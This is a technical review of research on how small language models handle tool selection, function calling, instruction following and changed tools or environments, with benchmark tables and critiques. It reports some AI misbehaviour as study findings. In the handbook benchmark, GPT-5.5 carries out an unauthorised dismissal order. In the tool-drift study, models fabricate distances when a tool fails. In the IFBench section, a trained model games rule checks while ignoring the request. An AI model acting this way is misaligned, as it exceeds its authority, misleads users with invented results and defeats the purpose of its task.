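The test set has 2,124 new requests for tools in the same catalogue. A request counts as a success only if the model's final set of tools is exactly right. The trained 1.7B, 4B and 8B models succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests.

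Zhou and colleagues prompted Maverick to do the task in four ways. It scored highest, at 30.6%, when it could reason and search up to six times before answering, without planning in advance. It scored 28.4% with a version of the ReAct loop that planned first, and only 10.1% with the students' own workflow.

Most of the students' improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised the 8B model from 20.5% to 36.2% before reinforcement learning added five points. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 35.7%. The learned selection stage beat taking BM25's top result by about 13 points.

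### Four new catalogues

Zhou and colleagues then tested the same models on other catalogues without further training. ToolBench G2 has 11,474 tools from the same online marketplace, about 9% of which also appear in G3. Gorilla covers machine-learning models, and CRAFT covers tools for mathematics, tables and questions about images. Each request in Gorilla and CRAFT needs only one tool, so the models skipped the planning stage. TaskBench requests each need several tools and come from new domains, including everyday services and multimedia. The figures are success rates in percent.

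| Model | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, best prompted method | 20.8 | 16.0 | 47.9 | 80.6 |
| Untrained 8B | 11.2 | 8.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Trained 1.7B | 23.7 | 21.2 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| Trained 4B | 23.5 | 19.7 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Trained 8B | 25.8 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 72.8 |

The skill clearly carried over to tools absent from training. The best evidence is that training raised the 8B model's success rate by 21 points on the training catalogue and by 15 to 22 points on the four new ones, though some of this gain may come from the trained model reasoning before it answered. The untrained model did not do so in these tests because its reasoning kept using up the token limit.

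The trained models beat Maverick on three of the four catalogues and lost on TaskBench. Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning needs some knowledge of the domain. The planner receives only the request, so it has to predict how the catalogue divides up the work, such as whether trimming a video and adding captions takes one tool or two. Tool selection transfers more easily because the model is given the tools' descriptions.

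This explanation is plausible, but domain knowledge can't fully explain the result. Maverick is about 50 times the size of the 8B student and presumably knows more about these domains, yet it also did worse than the trained 8B model when it had to plan first, scoring 36.9% with the students' workflow. It beat the student with ReAct, scoring 60.2%, when it could look at some tools before deciding what else it needed. This is especially helpful on TaskBench, whose three catalogues have only 23 to 40 tools each, because six searches returning ten tools each could show Maverick most of a catalogue. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a small model to work this way, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the method.

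TaskBench is also by far the smallest of the four tests, with 103 requests. Maverick's lead over the 8B student is eight requests, which could be partly or entirely chance. This is unfortunate because TaskBench, whose requests need several tools in an unfamiliar domain, is the test closest to a company's private workflow.

### How much the lead over Maverick means

Maverick came out in April 2025, 18 months before the study. The Qwen3 models date from the same year, so the comparison is reasonably fair in terms of age, but it provides little evidence of how small models compare with newer large ones.

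A bigger problem with the comparison is that the students were trained on about 20,000 requests, while Maverick was only prompted. A large model trained on the same requests would probably improve too. On the training catalogue, even the untrained 8B model did twice as well as Maverick when both used the students' workflow, so Maverick's low score there probably reflects a poor fit with that workflow more than a lack of ability.

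The test's answer key also suits the workflow. ToolBench's lists of correct tools came from recorded solutions, and some of those tools were unrelated to the user's request. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept a tool only if its documentation shared a meaningful word with the request, or if Maverick judged that the request described the tool's function in other words. They also removed tools that Maverick judged unnecessary. About 90% of the test requests remained. The filter makes the labels more sensible, but it favours tools that a word-matching retriever can find. It was applied to both ToolBench tests, while Gorilla, CRAFT and TaskBench kept their original answers, so the results on Gorilla and CRAFT don't have this problem.

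The students also had a chance to learn ToolBench's conventions, such as which of two nearly identical tools its answer key counts as correct. That would help explain why the 8B model's lead over Maverick fell from 10.9 points on the training catalogue to 5.0 on G2. The drop doesn't show that small models handle novelty worse than large ones, since a large model trained on the same catalogue might have had a similar drop.

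Comparing the three students with one another avoids most of these problems, because they had the same training. If size is the main cause, the gap between the 1.7B and 8B models should widen on new catalogues. It was 3.9 points on the training catalogue and widened to 8.7 on Gorilla and 9.7 on TaskBench, but narrowed to 2.1 on G2 and 1.1 on CRAFT. These mixed results cover only small models.

The experiment tests only the choice of tools. The models didn't fill in any arguments, run any tools or deal with errors. (Renaming or altering familiar tools is a separate test of transfer.)

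### Learning to write the call

*LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) deals with the next step, writing a correct call to a tool that the model has been given. It trained Qwen3 models in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference call and 0 otherwise. After each round, the trained model tried the training problems again, and Qwen3-32B compared each mismatched call with the reference and decided which was right. If it judged the trained model's call to be right, that call replaced the reference. Qwen3-32B also wrote new problems that had the same underlying difficulty as those the trained model had got wrong, but were set in different situations.

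Zhang and colleagues measured the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The benchmark, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, covers a wide range of functions, and its tasks include single calls, several calls at once, conversations with many turns, and requests that none of the available functions can satisfy. After four rounds, the 8B model's score on version 3 had risen from 66.3% to 74.9%, above the 69.3% of the 32B model that had generated and judged its data.

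The second round helped larger students more, adding 1.8 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 0.6B model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models finding correct calls sooner. A shortage of early successes also held back the 0.6B student in the SOD experiments.

The explanation is sound, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence for it. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports repeated runs of open models on the leaderboard's 800 multi-turn conversations. Between two runs of the same model under effectively identical conditions, 22 to 147 conversations changed from success to failure or the reverse. If 147 changes are equally likely to go either way, the multi-turn score typically moves by about 1.5 points ($\sqrt{147}\approx12$ conversations out of 800). The overall score is probably steadier because it also includes simpler tasks.

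A second benchmark, ACEBench, shows more clearly that the 8B model still falls short on agent tasks. It scored 43.3 on them, while Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 65.0. On ordinary function calls the two models were almost level, with the 8B model at 78.0 and Kimi K2 at 78.9.

Training on tool use can also make a small model worse at it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model whose accuracy on one group of BFCL tasks fell from 88.0% to 31.4% after fine-tuning on uncleaned tool data. The model got better at recognising when no function fitted the request, so it was probably declining too often. After fine-tuning on cleaned data, it came within 3.3 points of its original accuracy. A broad collection of examples is therefore not enough, because a small model can learn a faulty pattern from it that affects almost every call.

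### The function-calling leaderboard by model size

Models compared on leaderboards usually differ in release date and training as well as size, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in 2026, reduces this problem because its models come in many sizes but share a developer and generation. The Qwen team publishes scores for the 4B and 9B models that can be compared with those of the larger models. BFCL-V4, the fourth version of the BFCL leaderboard, adds web search and memory. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, DeepPlanning tests planning, and MCP-Mark tests how well agents operate services such as GitHub and a web browser. A dash marks a score missing from the published results used here.

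| Qwen3.5 model | BFCL-V4 | τ²-Bench | DeepPlanning | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 25.3 | 11.6 | – | – |
| 2B | 43.6 | 48.8 | – | – |
| 4B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| 9B | 66.1 | 79.1 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| 27B | 68.5 | 79.0 | 22.6 | – |
| 35B (3B active) | 67.3 | 81.2 | 22.8 | – |
| 122B (10B active) | 72.2 | 79.5 | 24.1 | – |
| 397B (17B active) | 72.9 | 86.7 | 34.3 | 46.1 |

In Qwen's BFCL-V4 results, scores rise sharply with size up to 9B and much less after that. The 0.8B model scores 25.3, and the 9B model scores more than two and a half times that. The 27B model scores only 2.4 points more than the 9B, and the 397B model only 6.8 points more. On MCP-Mark, however, the 397B model scores more than three times as much as the 9B, and on DeepPlanning nearly twice as much.

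Commercial models show the same contrast. In Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 *Qwen3.5* announcement, Claude Opus 4.5 led BFCL-V4 with 77.5, followed by the 397B Qwen model at 72.9 and Gemini 3 Pro at 72.5. GPT-5.2 scored 63.1, below the 9B Qwen model. But GPT-5.2 scored 57.5 on MCP-Mark, where the 9B model scored 13.4. The small models' MCP-Mark scores come from another developer, whose set-up may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. A high rank on the function-calling leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how well a small model handles longer work with real services.

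Training can matter more than size on the BFCL-V4 leaderboard, where the 9B model beat the previous generation's 235B model by 11 points. Alibaba Cloud credits most of the family's improvement after pre-training to reinforcement learning on "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive".

Small models from different developers vary just as widely. In the September 2026 model card for XHToken's *Spark X2.5 4B*, the model scores 65.1 on BFCL-V4, nearly 15 points above Qwen's 4B model and almost level with Qwen's 9B model. Google's 12B Gemma 4 model scored 37.4 in XHToken's tests, lower than XHToken's own 1.7B model, which scored 46.9.

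The same card gives results on τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench. Qwen's 9B model scored 79.1 on the older test and 9.3 on the newer one, while the 4B Spark model scored 75.1 and 30.4. XHToken lists no large models, so we can't tell whether a larger model's score would have dropped less.

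## Following kinds of instruction not seen in training

An agent that picks the right tool can still fail by breaking a rule about how to use it. If someone asks for a half-hour meeting with Priya, booking an hour is a failure even if the tool call is correctly formatted. To test whether skill at following rules transfers, researchers can train a model on some kinds of rule and test it on others, much as they did with tool catalogues.

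### Rules that a program can check

Many instructions are hard to score because people disagree about whether a reply is, for example, funny or too detailed. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with IFEval, a benchmark that uses only rules a short program can check. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more rules, drawn from 25 types such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden word or a reply entirely in capital letters.

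One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The model replies with a name, a place and a year. The program checks only the word count, so it passes this reply and would also pass one with the wrong name.

Another rule requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model writes this sentence in bold, the strict check records a failure because of the asterisks that mark bold type. The loose check tries eight versions of the reply, including one without the asterisks, and records a pass if any version obeys the rule. Some versions leave out the first or last line, so the loose check can also pass a reply that was over its word limit.

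A reply that obeys one of two rules scores 50% when scored by rule but zero when scored by prompt, which requires obeying every rule. In 2023, GPT-4 obeyed 83.6% of the rules under the strict check, and every rule in 76.9% of the prompts.

Rules that a program can check may also be easier to follow than other rules. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two versions of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect and was used in a randomized trial. The first version's prompt said to avoid long responses, and its replies averaged 3.8 sentences. The second version's prompt set a limit of two sentences, and the average fell to 2.3. But an instruction to challenge the user, which only one of the prompts contained, made no difference.

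### New kinds of rule

By 2025, models with as few as 2B parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted IFEval's 25 types of rule, which some developers had used to write training data. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new types of rule and 300 prompts based on unreleased user requests. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

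GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. A version of Tülu 3, an 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.2% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult rules for IFBench, so the drop reflects how difficult the rules were as well as how unfamiliar.

Another of their experiments isolated the effect of unfamiliarity by training a model on the same types of rule as the test, IFEval, but with different numbers. For example, sentence limits ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's own ranges. Training on wider ranges that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's ranges, and often better.

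### Training on more kinds of rule

Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 more types of rule for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They trained models by reinforcement learning (GRPO), using the checking programs to supply the reward. For a prompt with $n$ rules, the reward is

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the program's verdict on rule $i$ and $w_i$ is the rule's weight. Training on prompts with up to five or six rules worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though the test prompts have at most three.

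| Model | IFEval before → after | IFBench before → after | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.2 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 43.4 → 43.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 45.0 → 29.9 |

Scores on the new rules rose by 15 to 28 points. The gap between the tests narrowed for two of the models but hardly changed for Qwen2.5, whose IFEval score rose just as much. After this training, the best 7B and 8B models outperformed most of the leading models of the time; the main exception was OpenAI's o3. The right training could therefore make up for a large difference in size on this skill.

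But some of the improvement came from neglecting the user's request. One prompt asked for the most profitable price for a flower shop's plants, and required certain words, a minimum length and some highlighted text. The trained model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and never worked out the price. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for answering the request well, that score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on new rules was lost. This training run may also have been shorter than the others.

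### The drop by model size

As with function calling, comparing models within one family helps isolate the effect of size. The table below uses Qwen's published results for its own models and for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The 397B model's scores come from Alibaba Cloud's announcement. The drop is the IFEval score minus the IFBench score.

Drops in percentage points can be misleading when one test is nearly saturated. Most of these models score around 90% on IFEval, which leaves little room for a large model to pull ahead. A harder test would separate them more clearly even if all its rules were familiar. The last column therefore compares odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

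$$\Omega=\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}/(1-p_{\mathrm{old}})}{p_{\mathrm{new}}/(1-p_{\mathrm{new}})}.$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the success rate on IFEval and $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the success rate on IFBench. A model that falls from 90% to 60% goes from odds of 9 to odds of 1.5, so $\Omega$ is 6. A weaker model with the same $\Omega$ would fall from 75% to 33%, a drop of 42 points instead of 30.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Drop in points | Odds ratio $\Omega$ |
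|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5 (2026)** | | | | |
| 397B (17B active) | 92.6 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 3.8 |
| 122B (10B active) | 93.4 | 76.1 | 17.3 | 4.4 |
| 35B (3B active) | 91.9 | 70.2 | 21.7 | 4.8 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 76.5 | 18.5 | 5.8 |
| 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 | 27.0 | 5.9 |
| 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 6.1 |
| 2B | 78.6 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| **gpt-oss (2025)** | | | | |
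| 120B | 88.9 | 69.0 | 19.9 | 3.6 |
| 20B | 88.2 | 65.1 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| **Qwen3 (2025)** | | | | |
| 235B (22B active) | 87.8 | 51.7 | 36.1 | 6.7 |
| 30B (3B active) | 88.9 | 51.5 | 37.4 | 7.5 |
| 4B | 87.4 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 6.8 |
| 1.7B | 72.5 | 26.7 | 45.8 | 7.2 |

In the Qwen3 family, the drop does not grow as models shrink from 235B to 4B. It is larger at 1.7B, but that model may have had older training than the 4B and 30B models, which are updated versions from July 2025. In the Qwen3.5 family the drop does grow, from 16 points at 397B to 37 at 2B. It is smaller again at 0.8B only because that model breaks most of the familiar rules too. (The 0.8B model is also unusual in doing worse on IFEval when it reasons first: Qwen lists its score without reasoning as 52.1.)

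The Qwen3.5 4B model is only 3 points behind the 397B model on IFEval, but 17 points behind on IFBench. A developer choosing between them would badly underestimate the difference by testing only familiar kinds of instruction.

The odds ratios give less support to the idea that small models have special difficulty with new rules. Among the Qwen3 models, $\Omega$ stays between 6.7 and 7.5, even though their sizes differ more than a hundredfold. Among the Qwen3.5 models, it is lowest for the smallest and largest models and about 5 to 6 in between. The two largest Qwen3.5 models have lower ratios than the 4B and 9B models, which could be a real advantage of size. But near the top of the scale, a small change in score changes the ratio a lot. If the 27B model had scored 93 on IFEval instead of 95, its ratio would be 4.1 instead of 5.8. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute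 for AI, found a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated IFEval runs.

If small models were weaker at following rules and IFBench were harder, that alone would explain most of the widening in points. These two tests can't rule out that unfamiliarity also has an effect, because no benchmark here has new rules that are as easy as the old ones.

Training and release date also matter. The 4B Qwen3.5 model beats the 235B Qwen3 model on IFBench by 7.5 points. It also narrowly beats Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 58.0 in Alibaba Cloud's comparison. In *Olmo 3*, the first and second releases of a 32B reasoning model scored 47.6 and 68.1 on IFBench, while their IFEval scores differed by only five points. But by 2026 IFBench's rules had been public for months, so some newer models may have been trained on similar ones. Private tests are meant to avoid this problem.

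### System prompts with many rules

Agents usually receive far more rules at once. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 prompts based on 50 real agent applications, with an average of 1,723 words and about 12 rules per prompt. Some rules limit which tools the model may use, and others apply only under a condition, such as a formatting rule for replies above a certain length. Programs check some of the rules, and GPT-4o judges or helps judge the rest.

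The results include two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the difference between them is small:

| Llama 3.1 | All rules obeyed (%) | Conditional rules | Tool rules | Prompts with every rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.6 | 36.6 | 43.5 | 19.9 |
| 70B | 56.3 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 20.9 |

The larger model leads by less than three points overall and is slightly behind on the conditional and tool rules that are most typical of agents. No model obeyed every rule in more than 27.2% of the prompts, so large models had plenty of room to do better. These models are old, though, and the test scores a single response instead of a long series of actions. Two 7B models that academic researchers had trained specifically to follow instructions did worse than the 8B Llama model, obeying 47.2% and 44.3% of the rules.

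To find out why models break conditional rules, Qi and colleagues also took rules that four models had broken, removed the conditions and tested the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the models could follow those rules but had misjudged whether they applied. This judgment is probably harder in an unfamiliar workflow, since its conditions often depend on terms that only the company uses.

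Rare failures add up over many rules just as they do over many steps. If a model obeys each of 80 rules 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all of them in 45% of its replies. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules, and none produced a perfect reply with 80 rules or more.

A model can also appear to follow a rule when it would have done the same thing anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested 12 models on coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and ran tasks without particular rules to see what the models did by default. All 12 did worse on rules that went against a default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points compared with their overall scores. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 85.9% to 78.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, fell from 79.0% to 71.9%. The larger model was better at following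 rules, but it lost just as much when the rules went against its habits. (Anthropic doesn't publish either model's size, and the two come from different generations.)

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest test to a company's private workflow. It is built from company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each of its 65 tasks changes details in the handbook, such as who may approve a dismissal, so a model can't rely on a remembered version. The agent has to do office work with email, files and other tools, and passes only if it meets every requirement.

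In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 36.2% of its attempts. The lighter model in a family did not always do worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 11.2% and the lighter Flash-Lite 3.1%, both at high reasoning effort. DeepSeek V4 Pro and its lighter Flash version passed 6.9% and 7.3% at default effort, and 9.2% and 7.3% at very high effort. With 260 attempts per configuration, the DeepSeek models differed by only one attempt at default effort and five at very high effort. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra passed only 1.5%. The leaderboard includes none of the small Qwen models,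 so it can't show how much worse a 4B or 9B agent would do when following a long, unfamiliar handbook.

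## When tools change or the environment is new

Companies keep changing their software after an agent has learned to use it. They rename functions, retire old ones and alter the rules behind them, and someone may later want the agent to do a different job. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes under the name OpenAgent. They trained a 7B model on a fixed set of tools until it stopped improving, then changed one thing at a time.

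### Twelve tools, changed one at a time

The twelve tools search a database of places in Beijing. One returns a place's coordinates from its name, another returns a phone number from coordinates, and others work out distances or ticket prices. Answering a question can take up to six calls in a row. For example, to find the coordinates that go with a phone number, the agent must first look up the place's name. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory, and they used different places for training and testing.

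The paper trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions, one by supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories and the other (the RL model) by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward depending on a correct answer. It describes the resulting success rates as near-perfect, but its detailed results imply that the fine-tuned model answered 82% of the test questions correctly and the RL model 91%. The untrained model answered 29% correctly.

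The changes come in four tiers. Perception covers understanding the request and the tools, and interaction covers reacting to what the tools return. Reasoning means working out a new rule or a new order of steps. Internalization means applying the skill in a new domain, or recognising that a task is impossible. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost. Where Lv and colleagues changed several tools in separate runs, the figure is the average of those runs.

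| Tier | Change | Fine-tuned model | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Small talk surrounds the request | −7.0 | −30.3 |
| Perception | A random string replaces a tool's name | −17.1 | −5.3 |
| Perception | A tool keeps its name but does something else | −32.5 | −22.7 |
| Interaction | A tool returns an error, and another tool would work | −27.0 | −23.6 |
| Interaction | A tool returns nothing | −27.0 | −28.9 |
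| Interaction | An error message names a replacement tool | −24.9 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | A price tool applies a different discount | −9.6 | +1.1 |
| Reasoning | The chain of lookups runs the other way round | −42.6 | −47.7 |
| Internalization | Medical services replace places on a map | −23.1 | −3.5 |

Many of these figures understate the effect of a changed tool, because only some questions need that tool. In one test, the distance tool began rejecting its usual setting and returned a message that the setting must now be 3. About 28% of the questions concern distances, and the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy fell by 24 points, so it probably failed nearly every distance question it could answer before. In one example, it quoted the message, invented a meaning for the new setting and looked up an irrelevant phone number. The RL model repeated the call with the setting changed to 3.

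### Attachment to names, and answers to impossible questions

The fine-tuned model relied heavily on memorised tool names. Inserting a "1" into the name of the adult-ticket tool lowered its accuracy by 15 points, but the RL model's by less than one. Lv and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the model to match questions to names, whereas the RL model lost reward for wrong calls and so had to read the descriptions. This is plausible, but the RL model also trained with fixed names, and its accuracy fell by 23 points when a familiar name was given a new function. In one of those tests, the coordinate tool's new description limited it to returning a fixed location for the Eiffel Tower, but a trained model still used it to locate a place in Beijing.

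The fine-tuned model didn't always apply a new rule it had read. In one case, a tool reported a discounted price of 18.8, which, according to the tool's description, was now a tenth of the original price. The model repeated the new factor correctly but gave the original price as 94, the answer under the old rule for child tickets, instead of 188.

The RL model was much more sensitive than the fine-tuned model to how users worded their requests. Surrounding a request with polite, irrelevant chatter lowered its score by 30 points, over four times the fine-tuned model's drop, and rephrasing requests lowered it by 17 points, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. So reinforcement learning's advantage here was limited to reading about tools. Both models also did badly when the order of lookups was reversed, often following the old order even though the documentation gave the new one.

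Some test questions had no answer, because the user had left out necessary information or because the only suitable tool had failed. Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusal rate on questions with a failed tool from 12.2% to 0.2%. In one case, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, but the fine-tuned model's response gave a supposedly calculated distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL model usually detected the failure but often made up an answer anyway, in one case after generating the instruction "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters". Its training explains this fairly well, since every training question had an answer and an honest refusal earned no reward for correctness.

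Except on refusals, the trained models remained far better than the untrained one on most of the changed tests. With medical services, the untrained model scored 27%, the fine-tuned one 59% and the RL one 88%. The medical tools correspond one for one to the map tools, though, so the agent needed the same chains of calls under new names. Lv and colleagues also retrained both models with a commercial map service in place of the simulated distance tool and saw the same patterns.

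### Training on disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with disturbed examples making up 30% of the data. In some, an unexpected reply interrupts the plan, and the example continues with the right response. In others, an error makes the task impossible, and the example ends with a refusal. A third kind changes the names and descriptions of tools. The table gives the change in the model's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with unchanged tools, and the share of impossible tasks it refused.

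| Disturbed examples in training | Old name, new function | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Altered names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Training on all three kinds of exercise removes almost all of the loss, though the exact recovery for reversed order is uncertain because the paper's detailed results put the original loss at 52% instead of 28%. However, errors that name a replacement tool and errors with no way around them appear in both the training exercises and the test. Lv and colleagues generated the exercises without using the specific variations in the test, but they had anticipated these kinds of trouble. Reversed order is a fairer test because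 no exercise covered it. Training on altered names alone removed most of the loss from reversed order, perhaps because it taught the model to read the documentation.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of carry-over more directly in *AgentRobustBench*. They took 199 single requests from five tool-use benchmarks and disturbed them in 22 ways, most based on problems people had reported with real agent software. Some disturbances add typos or rephrase text, and others add duplicate tools. A third group makes names and descriptions misleading, such as by adding a tool whose name ends in "Budget" but whose description lists a higher cost. In the last group, the first call fails with an error such as a timeout, and the agent has to try again.

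Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model on disturbed examples that included no failed calls. When calls did fail, the model lost 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for a 3B model trained on clean examples, largely because it gave up less often. In another run, training on only noisy text and duplicate tools raised accuracy with misleading names from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading names raised it to 30.3%, almost three times the gain. Practice with other disturbances therefore helped, but less than practice with the same disturbance, which developers can provide only for problems someone has thought of.

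The benchmark also supports the finding that fine-tuned agents handle errors badly. A 3B model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 57.7 points when its first call failed, nearly twice as much as the same model did after reinforcement learning.

Ordinary software can repair some of the damage without any training. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, renamed arguments, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added distracting tools. Their program checks each call against the tool's current definition, reports any errors to the model and lets it correct the call. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, this raised the accuracy of the 9B Qwen3.5 model from 58.0% to 80.5%, while asking again without reporting the errors added only about two points. The program can't catch a correctly written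 call to the wrong tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) instead renames the tools to suit the model, using their descriptions to generate names that a small model is likely to recognise. These names worked better than the originals in nearly all of its tests.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

A new environment changes everything at once, including the goals and the available actions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments, then tested them in the other four. The five were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (question answering with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid). The table shows the change in score, in points, for the 3B model and then the 7B model.

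| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
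| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

The 3B and 7B models gained about 51 and 41 points on average in the environment where they trained, but only 3.32 and 3.44 in the others. Of the 40 transfers, 28 were positive, but few were large. Transfer between easy and hard tasks in the same environment was much better. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

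Training tended to transfer best between environments that required a shared skill. An untrained agent in WebShop often pasted the user's whole request into the search box. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and the 7B model's WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. ALFWorld was one of the hardest environments to transfer to, probably in part because it answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent new to it can't tell what went wrong.

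In the worst case, training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to rely on this list and then planned poorly without it. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. The 3B model instead lost heavily in ALFWorld, where the 7B model improved slightly. If reliance on the list were the whole explanation, both models should have lost points in the same environments. Either loss would have been hard to predict from the BabyAI scores, which rose by more than 20 points for both models.

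Training in several environments avoids some of this. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score stayed almost unchanged. The order of training also affected scores in environments the model had not trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order.

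### Which training environments transfer

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* what to train a model on when its eventual job is unknown. They trained an 8B Llama model by reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box through a grid. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on trajectories from every environment except Sokoban, because otherwise it almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld.

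| Trained in | Average length of what the agent reads at each step (characters) | Average steps per task | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

All twelve transfers were negative, whereas Xi and colleagues found mostly positive results. The difference is probably partly due to the starting point, because a model that has already been trained in an environment has performance there that can fall further. The model family and some of the environments also differed.

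The losses were smallest after training in environments that gave the agent a lot to read and required long plans. Realism and resemblance to the test mattered much less. For example, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve finding and handling objects, but training on ALFWorld lowered the ScienceWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on the abstract box puzzle lowered it only to 13.0%.

Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested one of the two properties by experiment. In about half of the agent's attempts, they added irrelevant text to what it read, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page during a household task. The combined success rate in unseen environments rose by between 6% and 33% in relative terms, depending on the starting model and the training environment. For instance, training on WebShop with the extra text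 gave an ALFWorld score of 25.8%, compared with 17.0% without it. However, Sokoban scores fell in some runs.

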